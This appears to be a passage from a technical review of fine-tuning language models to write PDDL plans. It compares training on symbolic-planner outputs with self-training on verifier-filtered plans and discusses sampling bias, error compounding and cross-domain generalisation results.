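The older data thus gives extra weight to valid plans that the older source wrote more often than the current model does. Suppose the older source gave the four-step plan a probability of 0.05 and the six-step plan 0.20. Dividing these by the current model's probabilities gives ratios of 1/6 and 2. Relative to the current model, the older data therefore favours the six-step plan by a factor of twelve, although both plans pass the verifier. The published ratio omits a constant, the current model's success rate divided by the older source's. Including it changes the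 balance between old and new data but not the factor of twelve.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude from this that their whole procedure is a special case of REINFORCE with binary rewards. That is too strong, because the effective reward is no longer 0 or 1. Kim and Barke derive the same kind of reweighting and add that it changes with every update, so the reweighting is not equivalent to training with another fixed reward.

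The reweighting can help or harm. In Kim and Barke's experiment on hard maths problems, a small model trained only on its own rare successes collapsed toward the few problems it could already solve. Samples from a guided version of the model gave it more varied successes to train on, which delayed or prevented the collapse. In their simulation with graded rewards, the source of samples favoured answers worth 0.5 over answers worth 1, and training got stuck at 0.5. Training on the model's own samples eventually found the better answers.

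A symbolic planner is an extreme case of an outside source of plans, since it typically returns one plan per problem. *GFT* (2026), a paper on combining imitation with reinforcement learning, shows that SFT on a single expert answer is equivalent to a policy gradient that rewards only an exact match and weights that reward by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of producing the answer. Other valid plans therefore earn no reward, but the model can learn from plans it would almost never have written itself.

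Developers may also keep only one plan per problem. Corrêa and colleagues kept the shortest, which adds a reward for brevity. If the invented model writes four plans and the developer keeps the shortest valid one, the four-step plan makes up 87% of the kept plans instead of 75%. More importantly, keeping one plan changes how much each problem counts.

### The bias to easy problems

With k independent samples, the chance of getting at least one valid plan is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

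| Chance of success per attempt | Valid plans expected from 4 samples | At least one valid in 4 | At least one valid in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

Suppose the developer samples four plans per problem. If the developer keeps every accepted plan, a problem that the model solves half the time supplies, on average, 50 times as many training plans as one it solves 1% of the time. Keeping at most one plan per problem reduces the ratio to about 24, which is still a large bias toward easier problems. The developer would need 276 samples for the harder problem to give it the same 0.94 chance of appearing in the training set as the easier one.

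Exact REINFORCE has the same bias. Its gradient for a problem is p, the model's probability of producing a valid plan, times the average gradient of that problem's valid plans, so a rarely solved problem has little effect on the weights. Sampling until each problem has a fixed number of valid plans removes the factor p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that training then maximises the average of log p instead of p, so raising p from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with a limited number of samples per problem, averaging over the valid ones gives an objective between p and log p, and that more samples bring it closer to log p.

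Researchers disagree about which objective is best. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to plain p, because a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under all of them, where every answer is correct. But in practice training stops well short of that optimum, and the weighting determines what the model learns first. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that a method close to the log objective outperformed GRPO on every model and task in its tests.

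Measurements on maths data confirm the bias. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a dataset of accepted answers to problems with five levels of difficulty. The hardest level was the largest in the original set, but over half of its problems were missing from the accepted data, and it supplied only 10.5% of the answers. Many of these problems were probably missing because they had too few attempts, since models in the same study eventually found correct answers to over 99% of a set of test problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore increases the number of samples from 2 to 10 to 100 as the problems get harder. This may be worthwhile only up to a point, since *HS-STaR* (2025) found that the hardest maths problems contributed much less to training than those at the edge of the model's ability.

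Reweighting cannot help if p is zero. Davis and Recht stress that fine-tuning on correct answers does not help when neither the model nor the engineer can produce any. A model that trains on its own plans can then progress only if training on easier problems enables it to solve harder ones.

### How errors compound in long plans

Hard planning problems often need long plans, and length alone makes success less likely. If each step is right with probability r, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the plan, then a plan with n steps is valid with probability rⁿ:

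| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 17% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 49% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The bias towards easy problems is therefore also a bias towards short plans. At 90% reliability per step, four attempts at a four-step problem almost always yield an accepted plan, while four attempts at a 35-step problem do so about one time in ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to show that success falls to 50% at a length of ln 0.5 / ln r, which is about 34 steps at 98% reliability and 69 at 99%. Compounding therefore also helps the developer, because if training on short plans halves the error rate per step, the model can write plans about twice as long with the same success rate.

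Both assumptions are rough. An impossible action makes a plan fail, but a legal, unhelpful one may only lengthen it. Errors may also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models look up words from a list, one per turn, and keep a running sum of the corresponding numbers. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When they put wrong sums in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in very large models. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did not have this weakness. The formula therefore likely overestimates how often models that answer without reasoning first will produce correct long plans.

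### Drift into unfamiliar states

Imitation learning, in which machines learn from demonstrations, offers an explanation for why one error leads to others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits. Over T steps on its own, the learner can make up to about T²ε mistakes, because one mistake may take it into states missing from the demonstrations, where its training helps little. With 20 steps and a 2% error rate, the bound is about 8 mistakes, compared with the 0.4 expected if errors did not spread.

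In the three-block problem, suppose all the demonstrations put C on the table. A learner that puts C on B instead has made a legal move, but it is now in an unfamiliar state, with C in the way of the goal. The learner's own accepted plans match its usual behavior better than an expert's plans do, but the filter removes exactly those attempts in which the learner went off course and did not recover.

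Quadratic growth is a worst case for the number of mistakes, and when a plan is scored only as valid or invalid, further mistakes cannot push its score below zero. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of demonstrations needed for imitation with the logarithmic loss used in SFT can stay constant as length grows, if the total reward has a fixed range and the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The main result also assumes that the learner's model can reproduce the expert exactly, which is doubtful for a small language model that answers immediately and learns from a planner that searches through thousands of states.

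Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner visited, and the learner trains on these examples and all the earlier data. The number of mistakes then grows with uTε, where u is the most mistakes that a single deviation can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In Blocksworld, u is small because the hand can always move a block again. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, u can be as large as the length of the whole task, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that asking the expert for help brings no advantage in the worst case.

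Corrected plans might help for the same reason as DAgger, since they start from the learner's own failures. They also include problems that the filter would have dropped, which offsets some of its bias toward easy problems. How much they teach about recovery depends on how the developer makes the corrections. Suppose the learner unstacks C from A, stacks it on B and stops. A correction that replaces the attempt with the standard four-step plan is just another ordinary demonstration. A correction that continues from the learner's state, by unstacking C from B, putting it down and then stacking A on B, shows how to recover. But SFT on that entire plan also makes the learner more likely to repeat the mistake. DAgger avoids this because it trains only on the expert's actions, and a developer can do the same by leaving the learner's steps out of the loss.

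## Experiments with plans written by a symbolic planner

A model that trains only on its own accepted plans learns nothing from the problems it never solves. A symbolic planner can solve many of those problems, so developers most often get their training plans from one. Models trained on these plans usually do well on new problems from the same domains. They do much worse when the plans get longer, and they almost always fail in domains outside the training data.

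### The recipe

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used a typical version of the recipe:

1. A program generates random problems in each domain, within limits that keep them solvable.
2. A symbolic planner solves each problem.
3. VAL checks the plans, and only those it accepts stay in the dataset.
4. A program deletes duplicates and divides the rest into training, validation and test sets.
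5. SFT trains the model to write the planner's plan after reading the domain and the problem.

The third step is useful even though planners rarely make mistakes. Some planners output plans in a format that VAL cannot read, so a program has to convert them, and VAL can catch errors in the conversion. The choice of planner also matters, because SFT teaches the model to imitate whichever plan the planner returned. Belcamino and colleagues used Probe, which looks for any valid plan, while other researchers used Fast Downward to find the shortest one.

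The problem generator needs as much care as the planner. *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models* (Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PlanGPT, reports hidden regularities in several standard generators. In Logistics, truck 1 always started in city 1, truck 2 in city 2, and so on. In Zenotravel, where planes carry passengers and burn fuel, every plane started with an empty tank, so a model could learn to refuel regardless of the fuel level. Rossetti and colleagues changed the generators and gave the objects random names. If they had kept the original generators for both training and testing, a model could have scored well by relying on these shortcuts.

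### Results within the training domains

In an early experiment, *Plansformer*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) started from CodeT5, a model trained on program code. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four domains on 14,400 Fast Downward plans. On new problems of the same size, 90% of the plans were valid in Blocksworld, 85% in Towers of Hanoi, 83% in Grippers and 77% in Driverlog. CodeT5 averaged 0.6% before fine-tuning.

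The problems were small, with at most five blocks in Blocksworld. When Rossetti and colleagues later tested Plansformer on larger problems from the International Planning Competition, it solved 11% in Blocksworld and 5% in Driverlog. It was also sensitive to names. On another team's Blocksworld problems, which used block names like "a" instead of "b1", 66% of its plans were valid. The problems may also have differed in other ways, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

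For PlanGPT, Rossetti and colleagues trained a separate model with 83 million parameters from scratch for each of eight domains. They trained each model on 63,000 problems, with up to four plans per problem, all generated by the planner LPG. Training on several plans for the same problem shows the model that a problem can have more than one solution.

They also changed the rule for ending training. After every epoch, they had the model write plans for a set of validation problems, checked the plans with VAL, and stopped training when the valid plan rate had not improved for five epochs. The usual rule stops training when the loss on the validation problems no longer falls. In the three domains whose training curves they show, the new rule led to longer training, and the valid plan rate rose during the extra epochs while the validation loss got worse. The loss is a poor guide to when to stop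 because it also penalises valid plans that differ from the target. With one plan per problem, the new rule raised the average valid plan rate over the eight domains from about 79% to 82%.

*Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies* (Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) compares PlanGPT with LPG, the planner that produced its training plans. LPG had up to five minutes per problem and solved at least as many problems as PlanGPT in seven of the eight domains. In Logistics, LPG solved 99.9% and PlanGPT solved 77.3%. PlanGPT did better only in Floortile, where a wrong move can make the goal unreachable. It solved 99.6% of the problems there, compared with 93.5% for LPG.

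Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026), in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*, repeated part of the work on competition problems from seven domains, with one plan per problem. PlanGPT solved 79% on average, and a fast, greedy search with Fast Downward solved 88%. PlanGPT again solved far more problems than the search in Floortile (97% against 34%) and far fewer in Logistics (43% against 100%). They also point out that PlanGPT needs a separate model for each domain and cannot accept a problem with more objects than its vocabulary holds. According to the conference slides for *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models* (2024), PlanGPT also fails to generalise to problems with more objects than it saw in training.

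A developer who has a PDDL file at run time is usually better off with a planner. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the task arrives in ordinary language and PDDL files exist only for the training problems.

In that situation the alternative is to put solved examples in the prompt. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Blocksworld. All the examples, both in the prompts and in the fine-tuning data, had three to seven blocks:

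| Model and method | Valid plans, 3–7 blocks | Valid plans, 8–9 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 S, 70 examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 70 examples in the prompt | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 S, fine-tuned | 96.3% | 81.6% |

The fine-tuned model learned from about 25,500 problems, so the comparison does not control for the amount of data. But the main advantage of fine-tuning is that it can use that many examples, which would not fit in a prompt. The fine-tuned model's lead over the best prompted models has since shrunk or disappeared. Gemini 3 Pro, with one solved example in its prompt, has written valid plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks. The old result probably still holds for small models that answer immediately.

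### What tests within the training domains can miss

All these tests used new problems from familiar domains. A model can do well on them without any general ability to plan, because many domains have a simple strategy that solves every problem. In Blocksworld, the model can put all the blocks on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. A model that has learned only this strategy is useful for Blocksworld planning, but the strategy will not help it plan package deliveries.

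In small domains, a model may not even need the routine. Two Blocksworld problems are the same puzzle if they differ only in the names of the blocks, and deleting exact duplicates does not remove these renamed copies. With four blocks, an empty hand and a complete goal arrangement, there are 5,256 ways to pair a starting arrangement with a different goal, but only 223 distinct puzzles. If 1,000 of these pairs go into the training set, about 99% of the remaining pairs have a renamed copy in it. A model could then score highly on four-block problems by recalling plans from training and swapping the names.

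Recalling whole plans cannot explain the results on larger problems. There are about 280,000 puzzles with seven blocks, more than ten times the number of problems Bohnet and colleagues used for training. Their model also scored 81.6% on problems with eight and nine blocks after training on seven at most, so it must have learned something that applies more widely within Blocksworld. A different kind of test is needed to show whether any of this carries over to other domains.

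### Longer plans and new domains

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, ran such tests on Qwen2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, described in ordinary language, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. They measured executable plans as well as valid ones and did not count plans of three actions or fewer as executable:

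| Test problems | Executable plans | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains, 3–16 actions | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Training domains, 17–32 actions | 42.3% | 34.8% |
| Two unseen domains | 20.1% | 0% |
| Two training domains with misleading names | 0% | 0% |

The model must have made far more mistakes per step on longer problems, because a constant error rate cannot explain the drop in success. Even if every short plan had only three actions, a 99.3% success rate would mean each step was right about 99.8% of the time. At that rate, a plan of 32 actions would succeed about 93% of the time, but the model's success rate was 35% on plans of 17 to 32 actions.

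Huang and colleagues tested several changes to the training on two unseen domains, Towers of Hanoi and Storage. Shuffling the order of the sentences in the problem descriptions raised the share of executable plans from 20.1% to 75.5%. When the model also learned to write out each action's preconditions and effects, every plan it wrote for the unseen domains was executable, but none was valid because none reached the goal.

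Huang and colleagues got better results with reinforcement learning. They trained the model on a tenth of the long problems, with a reward of 1 for each valid plan. An invalid plan received the length of the longest unbroken run of actions it shared with the reference plan, divided by the length of the reference plan. The valid plan rate rose to 41.5% on the remaining long problems and to 12.5% on the unseen domains. SFT on the same extra problems helped less with long plans. The 12.5% is the best transfer result among these fine-tuning experiments, but it covers only two domains and may come mostly from one of them.

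### Ten training domains and a small model

Belcamino and colleagues extended this kind of test to more domains with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. They took ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 4,000 checked examples for each. They used 80% of these 40,000 examples for training and the rest for validation. The test set had 100 new problems from each of the ten domains, plus 250 from each of two domains absent from training, Rover and Briefcase.

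After three epochs of SFT, which took about 54 hours on one graphics card, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of the new problems in the training domains. It failed on all 250 problems in each of the two unseen domains, so its true success rate in each is very likely below 1.5%.

Three variants of the training were meant to show why. The table gives the valid plan rate for each:

| Domain | Standard SFT | Renamed symbols | Compact plans | VAL reward |
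|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Floor-tile | 100% | 93% | 73% | 80% |
| Blocksworld | 90% | 100% | 4% | 92% |
| Child-snack | 91% | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| Spanner | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Satellite | 16% | 13% | 16% | 34% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 0% | 99% | 98% |
| Parking | 56% | 45% | 62% | 14% |
| Transport | 84% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Miconic | 95% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
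| **Average of the ten** | **82.9%** | **71.4%** | **72.2%** | **78.1%** |
| Rover and Briefcase (unseen) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

**Renamed symbols.** The first variant replaced the names of all actions, predicates, objects and types with codes such as "a_0" and "p_3". Each problem got its own codes, so "a_0" might mean "pick up" in one problem and "unstack" in the next. Belcamino and colleagues introduced the codes gradually, raising the chance of renaming from 0 to 100% over three passes through the data. The test problems also used codes.

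The average fell by 11.5 points, which Belcamino and colleagues take as evidence that the model depends on familiar words. But almost 10 of those points come from Maintenance, where the score fell from 98% to zero. In the other nine domains the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and Blocksworld improved. The model could evidently plan in most of its training domains without meaningful names, provided it had been trained to do so. Huang and colleagues' model, which scored zero on renamed domains, was trained only on ordinary names.

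Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that renaming removes the meaning of the words and also stops the model from learning what a symbol does in one problem and using that in the next. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) prompted models to write Python programs that solve any problem in a domain. The models sometimes did better when the PDDL contained only meaningless symbols. That task is different and involved no fine-tuning, but the result is another reason to doubt that planning in language models depends mainly on word meanings.

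**Compact plans.** The second variant kept the names and changed the format of the plans. The standard format puts a number before each action, brackets around it and the word "END" after the plan, as in `00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END`. The compact format has only `move truck1 depot1 depot2`. A program restored the missing parts before VAL checked the plans. Training took about 30% less time, but the success rate fell from 90% to 4% on Blocksworld and from 100% to 73% on Floor-tile. The average over the other eight domains hardly changed.

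The score of 4% is weak evidence that the model had learned the look of a Blocksworld plan and not its logic. It comes from a single training run, and Blocksworld scores were unstable even in the standard format, at 96% after the first epoch of SFT, 50% after the second and 90% after the third. The format may have caused the collapse, or training may have stopped at a point when the score happened to be low. Several runs with different random seeds would show which explanation is right.

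**VAL reward.** The third variant replaced most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. Belcamino and colleagues took the compact-format model after one epoch of SFT, when 51.9% of its plans were valid, and trained it further with GRPO. They did not start from the original model because it would have earned almost no rewards. For each problem the model wrote three plans, and VAL's report determined the reward:

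| VAL's report | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1 |
| Executable plan that misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Action with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

The valid plan rate reached 80.1% after half an epoch and was 78.1% at the end. On Blocksworld, the rate was 92%, compared with 4% for the compact model that had only imitated the planner. The reward training started from the one-epoch version, not from the collapsed model, so this does not prove that VAL's reward can repair such a collapse.

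The reward raised the score in Satellite from 16% to 34%, but in Parking the score was 14%, compared with 62% for three epochs of imitation. One possible reason is that hard problems produce few rewards. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all three plans fail 86% of the time, and if they also fail in the same way, the model learns nothing from them. But Satellite was also hard, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

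Reward training removes the need for a planner after the first epoch of SFT, but each epoch took about five times as long as an epoch of SFT because the model had to write and check several plans for every problem. The total time to reach the plateau was no shorter.

The reward also produced no transfer to Rover and Briefcase. Belcamino and colleagues found that the failed plans had correct syntax and few impossible actions. The model mostly repeated loops of actions or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Huang and colleagues' executable but invalid plans show the same weakness. In a new domain, both models could often generate legal actions but could not pick out the useful ones.

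Belcamino and colleagues call their result of zero strong evidence of a gap in their own setting, but they do not claim that it applies to all fine-tuning. They tested one small model, ran each training once and had only two unseen domains. Ten training domains may also be too few for general planning skills to emerge.

### Does a larger model or another domain help?

Another study measured transfer from one domain to another. Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024), in *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, trained models on 200 Blocksworld problems and tested them on Logistics, then did the reverse with 400 Logistics problems. The results fit the general pattern:

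| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallagani and colleagues | CodeT5 | One of four domains | The other three | None |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | Logistics | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Logistics | Blocksworld | 3.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, SFT | Qwen2-7B | Eight domains | Two others | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | Qwen2-7B | Eight domains | Two others | 12.5% |
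| Belcamino and colleagues, all variants | Qwen3-1.7B | Ten domains | Two others | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3.1% is not a real exception, since it solved 3.6% of four-block problems before any fine-tuning. Increasing model size from under two billion to eight billion parameters makes no visible difference in these results, and neither does increasing the number of training domains from one to ten, though both ranges are narrow.

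Transfer is possible for much larger models, so the zeros in the table do not reflect a limit on language models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks with random names, including many in domains it did not recognise, although the two solved examples it was given came from other domains. It differs from the fine-tuned models in size, training data and its long reasoning before each answer, and the comparison cannot show which of these explains its better results.

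Training on one domain can also make a second one easier to learn. Pallagani and colleagues trained their Blocksworld model further on 14,400 Towers of Hanoi plans. It then solved 97% of new Hanoi problems, while CodeT5 trained only on the same Hanoi plans solved 85%. The first model had more training in total, but the gain suggests that some of what it learned from Blocksworld was useful. Li and colleagues found that training on Blocksworld and Logistics together did no harm overall. With the same number of examples per domain, it gave better results in five out of seven comparisons in each domain. A developer who needs several domains can therefore train on all of them together instead of relying on transfer.

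### Choosing the training plans

A planner can produce more plans than a developer can train on, so the developer has to choose how many to use and which ones. The number needed depends heavily on the domain. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B solved 43.9% of new four-block problems after training on 100 random examples and 91.3% after 1,000. In Logistics, which needs longer plans, it solved 2.8% after 100 examples, 72.7% after 1,000 and 94.7% after 4,000.

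Additional examples help less as the dataset grows. The model needed about 20,000 random examples to reach 99% on five-block problems. There are only 2,104 distinct five-block puzzles, ignoring block names, if the goal specifies where every block goes. The model therefore saw each puzzle nine or ten times on average, with different block names, rather than learning a general rule from a few cases.

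Random sampling fills much of this data with near copies, so Li and colleagues designed a method to avoid them. They turn the starting state and goal of each problem into a graph, with a node for each block and an arrow for each relation between blocks. They then sort the graphs into as many clusters as they want training examples and keep the problem nearest the centre of each cluster. Text similarity does not work well for this purpose because swapping two blocks can change the solution completely while changing only a few words of the description.

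With this selection, about 7,500 five-block examples were enough for 99%, which cut the training time from 40 to 15 hours on an A100 graphics card. The gains on smaller training sets are harder to judge. Li and colleagues report that 100 selected Blocksworld examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.7%, compared with 61.8% for random ones. But they also report 61.8% for training and testing on four-block problems only, while the selection experiment is supposed to cover three to six blocks. In Logistics, the selected examples scored 73.0%, but the score for 1,000 random examples is 62.3% in one table and 73.0% in another. The gain is therefore either about 11 points or zero, depending on which table is correct.

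The results for Llama-2-7B, an older open model, do not conflict in this way. Selection improved its Blocksworld score by 1 to 7 points, and most of these gains were within the variation between runs. Diversity therefore probably helps, but by less than the headline figures when the training set is small.

The length of the training plans matters too. Bohnet and colleagues trained separate models on easy and hard problems and tested each on both kinds:

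| Trained on | Valid plans, easy problems | Valid plans, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks (easy) | 96.3% | 34.2% |
| Blocksworld, 8–20 blocks (hard) | 98.3% | 67.0% |
| Logistics, 1–2 packages (easy) | 99.8% | 10.8% |
| Logistics, 3–5 packages (hard) | 98.0% | 63.4% |

Hard problems look like the better choice for training here, since using them reduces accuracy on easy problems little or not at all. Li and colleagues' results are less clear. With 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved the most six-block problems (70.6%) after training on six blocks, but it then solved only 74% of three-block problems, compared with 98% after training on four blocks. Training on five blocks gave the best average over all four sizes for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B.

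The amount of data may explain the difference, because 1,000 examples cover a much smaller share of the six-block problems than of the four-block ones. The sets also differ in range. Bohnet and colleagues' hard Blocksworld set ran from 8 to 20 blocks and so contained a variety of lengths, while each of Li and colleagues' sets had a single size. It is therefore sensible by default to mix problem sizes, up to those with the longest plans the model will need, and Bohnet and colleagues also suggest combining easy and hard problems. For tasks with safety constraints, the developer can also favour problems in which the constraint forces a different plan, as Xu and colleagues did.

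## Experiments with a model's own accepted plans

A developer without a symbolic planner can get training plans from the model itself. The model attempts a set of problems, a verifier discards the failed plans, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest with SFT. The fine-tuned model then attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats. The verifier still needs the action rules, and the loop can only start if the model already solves some of the problems.

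*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used this loop on questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning, and training kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, it received the correct answer as a hint and wrote reasoning to fit it. GPT-2 was too weak for the loop to work even on arithmetic. Training also kept some bad reasoning when guesses were often right, as with yes-or-no questions. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) measured the effect of keeping bad reasoning on logic puzzles. Training on every solution with a correct answer gave 80% accuracy on new puzzles, and training only on solutions with certified reasoning gave up to 86%. A valid plan is much harder to guess than a yes or no, but VAL checks only the plan, not the reasoning before it.

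Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simpler method of sampling outputs, keeping the accepted ones and training on them. The samples often come from a stronger model. For example, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 successful runs of a 235-billion-parameter one. The stronger model then has the same role as the symbolic planner in the previous section's experiments.

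### Five rounds with Qwen3 4B

In the same study that links SFT on accepted plans to REINFORCE, Corrêa and colleagues tested the loop without a stronger teacher. They used the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and trained a separate copy for each of three domains. Each domain had 1,000 problems, with 2 to 10 blocks in Blocksworld, 1 to 5 vehicles in Rovers and 1 to 7 boxes in Sokoban. The prompt included the PDDL files and two solved problems from other domains, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

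In each round, the current model attempted all 1,000 problems, and VAL checked the plans. The next round's training set drew on the accepted plans from all rounds so far, along with the reasoning that led to them, and held at most one plan per problem. If a problem had several valid plans, Corrêa and colleagues kept the shortest, breaking ties by choosing the one with the least reasoning. They also tried keeping several plans per problem and breaking ties at random, but the models then did worse.

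The table shows how many of the 1,000 problems the model solved, averaged over three runs:

| Rounds of training | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 131.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 201.0 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 206.6 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 192.3 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 205.6 | 96.6 |
| **Increase** | **196%** | **401%** | **196%** |

Most of the gain came in the first two or three rounds. The percentage gains are large partly because the model started so low, and after five rounds it still failed on 79% to 90% of the problems. Belcamino and colleagues' smaller Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a planner's plans, solved 90% of its Blocksworld test problems. The problems were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a developer who has a planner should use it to produce the training plans.

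The model also became more consistent. Before training, it solved about 52 Blocksworld problems in each of the three runs, but only 5 problems in every run. After five rounds, it solved 38 in every run. The number solved in all three runs rose from 1 to 105 in Rovers and from 9 to 60 in Sokoban. Part of the improvement therefore comes from problems the model could already solve occasionally.

Problem size cannot be the only reason for the low starting score. If all sizes from 2 to 10 blocks were equally common, about 111 of the Blocksworld problems had two blocks. The untrained model solved only 52 problems in total, so it must have failed on more than half of the two-block problems. Mistakes in the output format are one possible cause, and a breakdown of the failures by type would show how much of the gain came from fixing the format.

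### The effect of filtering

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the Blocksworld experiment without the filter, so the model trained on its failures as well:

| Rounds of training | Solved, with filtering | Solved, without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 84.3 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 79.3 |

For the fifth round, the filtered training set had 356 examples and the unfiltered one had 4,017. The model trained on the filtered set solved 94% more problems than the one trained on the unfiltered set.

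The difference evidently comes from the failed plans in the unfiltered set, not from a shortage of valid ones. The first five passes without filtering produced about 373 valid plans in total, some of them for the same problem. If the unfiltered set included them all, it had about as many valid plans as the filtered set, plus more than 3,600 failed ones.

The improvement from unfiltered training is more surprising. When a model trains on a fair sample of its own outputs, the expected first update is zero, because the outputs only repeat what the model already does. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the model became more familiar with PDDL syntax and better at following the instructions. The sampling temperature of 0.6 may also have contributed. It favours the model's most likely tokens, so a choice between two tokens at 70% and 30% becomes about 80% and 20%. Training on such samples makes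 the model favour those tokens more strongly, which helps if they are usually right.

The filtered version keeps only plans that VAL accepts and only one plan per problem, so the 94% reflects both choices. A run that kept every valid plan would isolate the effect of VAL. Corrêa and colleagues mention that such variants did worse than the shortest-plan rule, but give no figures.

### Known problems and new ones

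The study's main weakness is that it tests the model on the same problems the model attempts in each round. Corrêa and colleagues did this deliberately to see how far a model can get on a set of problems using only its own solutions. But by the fifth round, the model had trained on accepted plans for many of the test problems, so the scores do not show how well it would do on new problems, even in the same domain.

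However, simple recall cannot explain much of the result. The fifth model had trained on plans for up to 356 Blocksworld problems and solved about 154. Even if all 154 were among the 356, it failed on about 200 problems for which it had seen a valid plan. The untrained model supplied plans for about 52 of the 356, so the next four models together must have solved about 300 problems that no earlier model had solved.

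Some of those 300 were probably due to luck. The untrained model solved a largely different set of problems in each run, so it would also have solved new ones by trying again. A useful control would be to give the untrained model five attempts at every problem and count how many it solves at least once. To measure learning that carries over to new problems, the developer would have to keep some problems out of the loop for testing. Neither test is difficult, and the second is standard in the experiments with planner-written plans.

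### Why longer plans appear

In Blocksworld, the untrained model's valid plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth model found many with up to 35. Corrêa and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned more than simple tricks such as correct formatting. When two generations solved the same problem, their plans were often the same length, with no clear trend, so the later models must have been solving harder problems rather than padding their plans. The average amount of reasoning fell slightly in Blocksworld and Sokoban and rose slightly in Rovers, so longer reasoning does not explain the improvement.

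Corrêa and colleagues' explanation is that the model uses simple plans from early rounds as building blocks for longer ones. A simpler explanation is that the model makes fewer mistakes at every step. Errors compound over a plan, so making fewer of them shows up most clearly in long plans, even if the model has learned nothing specific to long plans. The published results fit both explanations.

Corrêa and colleagues call the longer plans out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning success on problems unlike those in the training data. This is accurate relative to the first round's data, but each long plan that passes VAL joins the training set, so a 35-step plan may resemble plans the fifth model was trained on. The problem set also limits how long plans need to be. In Blocksworld, putting ten blocks on the table and restacking them takes at most 36 actions, so the fifth model was already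 close to the limit.

The same progression occurs outside planning. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models trained on their own filtered answers to arithmetic, string and maze problems advanced to problems far harder than those they started with. The filters were only majority votes and checks on answer length, so a rough filter can be enough on some tasks.

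### Model collapse

When a model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs, rare outputs gradually disappear and quality falls, which researchers call model collapse. Corrêa and colleagues ran their loop for up to ten rounds. Improvement slowed after the fifth, but they saw no sign of collapse. They leave open whether filtering prevents it or only delays it.

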